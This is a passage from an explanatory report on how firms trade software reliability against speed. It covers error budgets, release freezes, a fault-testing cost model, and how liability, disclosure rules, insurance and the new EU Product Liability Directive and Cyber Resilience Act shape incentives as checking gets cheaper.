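| Checks that no team can waive | Android engineers rolled back larger Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones |
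| Saved time set aside for prevention | Maintenance costs fell 20% at DuPont plants and rose 7% at comparable ones |
| Pay tied to security | Microsoft's counts of protections and repairs |
| Error budgets | Descriptions by Google's engineers |
| Limits on the size of changes | DORA's surveys, which link small changes to easier work and better products |
| Public reliability targets | Google's description of its own contracts |

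Only the top two rows compare failures, or the cost of preventing them, with and without the device. The DuPont result comes from chemical plants.

**Checks that no team can waive** deal with the drift that Rasmussen describes, because nobody can quietly skip them in a busy week. They suit problems that a machine can detect with almost no false alarms, which is why Google turned only its most reliable warnings into compiler errors. Compulsory human review is weaker because it can't make anyone read the code. At the company whose pull requests tripled, it could have kept the share approved by a person at 89% without those pull requests being read. Microsoft uses defaults for this purpose, and they now stop 83% of its build systems from fetching code from unapproved sources. The remaining 17% may be the harder cases.

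**Limits on the size of changes** should shorten failures, and probably prevent some, because a reviewer can follow 50 lines better than 1,000. But a team can obey these limits by splitting a large change and merging all the pieces on the same afternoon, so they preserve the gain in reliability only if something else limits the total amount of code merged.

**Expanding checking capacity before output grows** can relieve overloaded reviewers, but it can also release a queue of waiting code. Spotify strengthened its controls after its volume of changes had doubled, and doing so earlier would presumably have been safer. In the weak-link model of Demirer and colleagues, however, a team receiving ten times the usual amount of code used up 99% of the gain when its checking capacity doubled. The firm therefore has to decide how to use the new capacity. Reserving a fifth of reviewers' hours for deeper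 checks of payment code would keep some of the gain that a general increase would lose.

Hilton, Warner and Bramley describe a temporary version of this. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features and 5% on reliability can agree to split its time evenly between them while the service is missing its target. The firms in Repenning and Sterman's successful cases did something similar with their savings, but didn't wait for performance to fall first.

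**Public targets** are harder to loosen quietly. For its workplace apps, Google might promise customers 99.9% availability each quarter, with penalties in the contract, and set itself a stricter internal target. The public target only sets a minimum. If the service already runs at 99.95%, the team could let downtime double without breaking a 99.9% promise.

### When slower releases hurt users

A freeze also delays repairs. Suppose an ordinary bug causes failures equal to one minute of downtime a day, and the fix is ready when a two-week freeze begins. Thurgood's policy exempts only security fixes and the most urgent problems, so the fix could wait until the freeze ends, adding the equivalent of 14 minutes of downtime, a third of the monthly budget. Google's best-practice guide avoids this by also allowing fixes for whatever is causing the errors. Google Cloud describes a team whose reliability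 engineers block releases when the budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

Changes also pile up while they wait to be released. Google freezes some services over events such as Black Friday, and Hilton, Warner and Bramley say it expects an unusual number of failures the week after, when the backlog reaches users. They advise having developers work on reliability during a freeze instead of writing features for later. They also allow product managers a few overrides, which they call silver bullets, for urgent launches. Each override counts as a failure, and the team has to investigate why it was needed.

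The right release speed depends on the product. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for YouTube than for its business software, because YouTube was changing quickly and its users were mostly consumers. For a company's internal tools, managers may reasonably decide that a new version is worth some inconvenience to the staff.

Past some point, users can't notice extra reliability. If a phone and its connection work 99% of the time, a service with 99.99% availability reaches its user 98.990% of the time, and one with 99.999% reaches them 98.999% of the time. That improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and it takes time the engineers could have spent on something users would see. The argument is weaker for a hospital or an airline, where an outage stops everybody's work at once, unlike a bad connection on one person's phone.

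## Which laws and liabilities push firms towards reliability?

A firm can loosen its own error budget in a bad quarter, but it can't loosen a law. Laws can also make firms account for losses that would otherwise fall on their users. They can set minimum standards, make firms compensate people their software harms, or require firms to disclose flaws. Insurance then affects who ends up paying. Cheaper checking can expose differences in how strict these four instruments are.

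### The same saving under different rules

In the release-time model, the firm's program starts with 100 faults, and each day of testing costs $5,000. Each fault that escapes testing costs the firm an extra $5,000 and its users $20,000. The old tools find 5% of the remaining faults each day, and the better ones find 10%.

| Rule | Old tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 32, 20 faults left | Day 23, 10 faults left |
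| At most 4 faults may remain | Day 64, 4 faults left | Day 32, 4 faults left |
| At least 64 days of testing | Day 64, 4 faults left | Day 64, 0.2 faults left |
| Firm pays its users' losses | Day 64, 4 faults left | Day 39, 2 faults left |

With the old tools, a limit on faults, a fixed number of testing days and liability for users' losses all produce identical software. With better tools, a firm allowed to ship 4 faults still ships 4, but in half the time, much as makers of flight software can meet DO-178C for less money. Fixing the number of testing days puts the whole gain into reliability, but the firm spends its last weeks looking for faults when very few remain. A firm that pays its users' losses halves its faults and ships 25 days sooner.

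Under liability, the firm still uses part of the gain for speed. If it had kept testing for 64 days, only 0.2 faults would have escaped, so its offset is about 48%, compared with 38% under no rule. If competition then doubled the cost of delay, 4 faults would escape again. Introducing liability makes software more reliable, but a fixed amount doesn't protect later gains from growing pressure to ship.

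No regulator can count the faults left in a program, so standards in practice require evidence or particular working methods. How much of the gain from better tools these standards preserve depends on whether the tools let firms produce that evidence with less work.

### Who should pay for a security hole?

The firm in the release-time model can respond to liability only by testing for longer, but a real vendor can also raise its price and sell to fewer people. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models a vendor with this option, whose customers' security depends on one another because attacks can spread from unpatched computers. It compares three policies: the vendor pays customers' losses from attacks, the vendor pays the cost of installing patches, or the government sets a minimum standard for security.

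Making the vendor pay for losses worked poorly in most cases. August explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* that even when the vendor invests more in security, it tends to restrict use through its price to limit its potential liability, so some people go without software that would have been worth having.

The best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that happen before the vendor has a patch. If they are rare enough, a government standard can work better than both kinds of liability. If they are common and patches are fairly cheap to install, the best policy is for the vendor to pay part of the installation cost, for example by offering a discount to customers who agree to patch promptly.

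AI could strengthen the case for sharing patching costs if it mostly helps attackers find holes first, because zero-day attacks would become more common. It could strengthen the case for standards if vendors use it to scan their own code before release. The model concerns attacks that spread between customers. An accounting program that adds up one customer's invoices wrongly doesn't endanger the next customer, so the argument against paying for losses is weaker for ordinary bugs.

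### Does publishing a flaw get it fixed?

Someone who finds a security flaw can tell only the vendor or make it public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that publishing a flaw makes the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of patching each flaw on any given day, half of its flaws would still be open after about 34 days. If publication raised that chance to 5%, half would still be open after about 14 days.

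The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that the researchers had released, covering 2001 to 2003, and the raw comparison shows the opposite, with public flaws staying open longer than private ones. Both results could be right, because people who find a very dangerous flaw may prefer to tell the vendor privately, and vendors hurry to fix dangerous flaws. Secrecy would then look more effective than it is. The estimate of two and a half therefore depends on how well it adjusts for such differences.

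Publicity presumably works by threatening a vendor's reputation. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw became public. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, far more than most patches cost to write. The price fell further if the vendor had no patch ready.

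Competition may strengthen this effect by giving unhappy customers somewhere else to go, but the evidence is mixed. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared. Rivals with the same flaw affected how soon a vendor patched, and so did vendors in unrelated markets, perhaps because the first patch shows attackers where to look in the other products. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found that browser makers patched faster in a more concentrated market, though less so when one of them was very dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so their makers may behave differently from firms that sell software.

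These studies measure how quickly vendors repair flaws, not whether the threat of publicity makes them ship fewer, which is what would preserve the gain from cheaper checking. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors were quicker to patch flaws that expose or corrupt data than flaws that let attackers knock a system offline. They also found that vendors reacted faster under legislative pressure.

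### What insurance does to the incentive

Suppose the firm in the table must compensate its users for all their losses, so each escaped fault costs it an extra $25,000, and it buys a policy that pays 80% of that. If the insurer charges every software firm the same premium, the firm bears only $5,000 per fault, as it did before it had any liability. With the better tools, it ships 10 faults instead of 2. If the insurer can see how well the firm checks its code, the insurer can add $20,000 to the premium for each extra fault it expects, and the firm goes back to shipping 2.

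Insurers can ask whether a firm keeps backups or uses strong sign-in, but they can't easily find out whether its tests would detect a fault. Many firms don't know this about their own tests. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance was doing less to improve firms' security than governments and businesses had hoped.

### Europe's new liability law

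From 9 December 2026, software, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, will count as a product under EU liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products first put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from the 9th.

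A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The test is safety, not fitness for use, so a calendar app that crashes every day but harms nobody isn't defective. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The table assumes that a court finds the software defective.

| Failure | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| An insulin pump's software gives a wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes |
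| An update to a smart freezer thaws a family's food | Yes |
| A storage service destroys someone's private photos | Yes, unless they can recover them for free |
| A payroll program underpays staff | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A shop loses orders while Cloudflare is down | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A program corrupts a dentist's business records | No, because the data are for professional use |

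Most of the failures described in earlier sections are in the lower half of the table. Their victims may still have a claim under other laws or contracts, but the directive adds nothing for them. The directive raises c2, the cost to the firm of an escaped fault, mainly for software that can injure people, damage their belongings or destroy their files.

For that software, the increase could be large. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the old €500 excess on property damage disappears. Suppose the freezer update spoils €80 of food in each of 10,000 homes. Nobody could claim for a loss that small under the old rules, but the manufacturer could owe €800,000 under the new ones. Few people would go to court over €80, but the directive also allows claims on behalf of a group of victims, and claims by anyone who has taken over a victim's rights, such as a household insurer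 that has paid for the food.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard with software. So a court must presume a defect if the firm withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely. The firm can rebut these presumptions. But it can't use contract terms to escape liability, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what it owes.

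A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of those will be late. Less than four months before the start date, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Victims in the late countries may at first have to rely on the old rules.

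The directive's effect on reliability won't be measurable for years. The directive doesn't cover products on the market before its start date, and the European Commission's first review is due by December 2030.

### A security standard with a reporting clock

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a standard and imposes a disclosure duty. It covers products with digital elements, including baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs, but mostly excludes pure online services. It is a regulation, so it binds firms directly.

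According to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines. A firm that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due within two weeks of a fix being ready. For a severe security incident, the firm has a month to send the final report.

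Firms send these reports to authorities, so the reports don't put the same pressure on them as publication does, although firms must also inform affected users. Firms have fixed deadlines for the reports but not for the repair, which they must make "without delay".

The main duties start in December 2027. Firms will have to ship products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A firm's breach of the Act could also help a victim in court, because under the liability directive a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective.

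The Act concerns security only. A program that miscalculates a pension can comply with every part of it.

### The United States has mostly left this to contracts

American federal law has no equivalent of either measure. Vendors' licences usually limit their liability for failures, so a customer that suffers an outage often gets only what its contract provides.

The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress has not done so. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, points out that improving security and compensating victims often call for different rules. A law meant to compensate victims should require payment whenever someone gets hurt, while one meant only to improve firms' behaviour could excuse a firm that had done everything reasonable.

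The federal government also tried to use its power as a customer. From 2022, it directed agencies to use only software whose makers had signed a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the policy and left each agency to decide, arguing that the policy had put compliance ahead of security. A signed statement also sets a fixed standard, so it doesn't require suppliers to check more as checking gets cheaper.

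American firms can't ignore the European rules, though, because both apply to products that they sell in the EU.

### When the legal standard rises with the tools

In March 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. A radio receiver would have picked up the storm warnings, but hardly any tugs carried one, so the owners could fairly claim to have followed the custom of their trade. In 1932 the appeal court held them responsible anyway, because radios had become cheap and reliable and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

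American judges often treat a firm as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, and they could apply this reasoning to software. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $1,000. A firm could reasonably skip a two-week expert search that costs $8,000, but it would be careless to skip a $50 AI scan that finds the same flaw. Cheaper checking would therefore raise the standard firms must meet, without any change in the law.

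Similarly, under Europe's liability directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by not looking for defects. If the firm can still update the software, the test covers the whole time the firm controls it. If a flaw is undiscoverable in 2026 but a scanner can find it in 2028, a firm that is still updating the program will probably lose this defence. Finland will not allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

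A better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so a firm that uses ordinary tests won't become liable just because a rival has proved its own code correct. The cost of checking also doesn't affect the European defence, because a firm can't argue that a discoverable defect would have been too expensive to find.

The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable flaws is also likely to become stricter in practice, because cheap scanners make more flaws known. A firm might then prefer not to scan, but the Act also requires regular testing.

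The American lawyer Jim Dempsey has proposed a more explicit system. *On Software Liabilities* (2024), a commentary reposted by Vumetric, describes his three groups of flaws: easy ones the vendor should have found, hard ones nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and those in between. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports his view that deciding everything case by case would be too slow, so the law needs a list of clear dos and don'ts. AI keeps moving flaws from the hard group to the easy one, so lawmakers would have to update the list regularly. If they promised immunity to firms that followed an old list, those firms could comply at ever lower cost, like the firm in the first table that is always allowed to ship 4 faults.

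A rising standard can also discourage improvement. If a regulator sets each firm's target from that firm's own record, a firm that finds more flaws this year faces a harder target next year, so it may choose not to look for them. Basing the standard on what the whole industry could do, as the court did in the tugboat case, is safer.

### Small firms, paperwork and slower repairs

Legal compliance has fixed costs. If advice and documentation cost €30,000, that comes to 3 cents per customer for a product with a million customers and €30 for one with a thousand. Januschewsky, who has worked in communications since 1989 and now builds his own tools with an AI coding agent, planned to start testing his first app for other users a few days after the directive takes effect. He thinks the directive matters more than the EU's AI Act to small businesses that make software. AI has made it easy for people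 like him to produce software, and the directive holds them responsible as manufacturers.

Under the directive, a larger manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation from a small company that supplies it with a software component, though injured people can still claim against both. Volunteers who write open-source code outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. This liability gives firms a reason to update the old libraries they tend to neglect, but it may also lead them to demand more free fixes from volunteers.

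Larger businesses have objections too. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes a March 2026 meeting in Brussels where business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws would lead to more lawsuits. A business group has asked the Commission to explain when courts should presume a defect.

Box-ticking becomes a bigger problem as checking gets cheaper, because AI can write compliance documents as easily as it writes tests that check very little. A regulator that asks for evidence of testing may get thousands of pages of it. Documents protect a firm less against liability, which depends on whether the software hurt somebody, although the firm will still bring them to court.

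The law could also slow down repairs if firms fear that a faulty update will make them liable or that fixing a flaw will look like admitting fault. The directive partly addresses both fears. A firm can be liable for failing to provide a necessary security update as well as for providing a bad one, so withholding an update is risky too. Releasing an update doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective.

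The directive treats an updated product as new if the update makes it more dangerous and changes what it was designed to do in a way the firm's original risk assessment did not foresee. The ten-year period for claims then starts again. A bug fix doesn't restart it, and neither should a rewrite in a safer language that keeps the product's purpose the same. So the directive makes it somewhat more expensive for firms to use better checking for riskier changes, but not for repairs.
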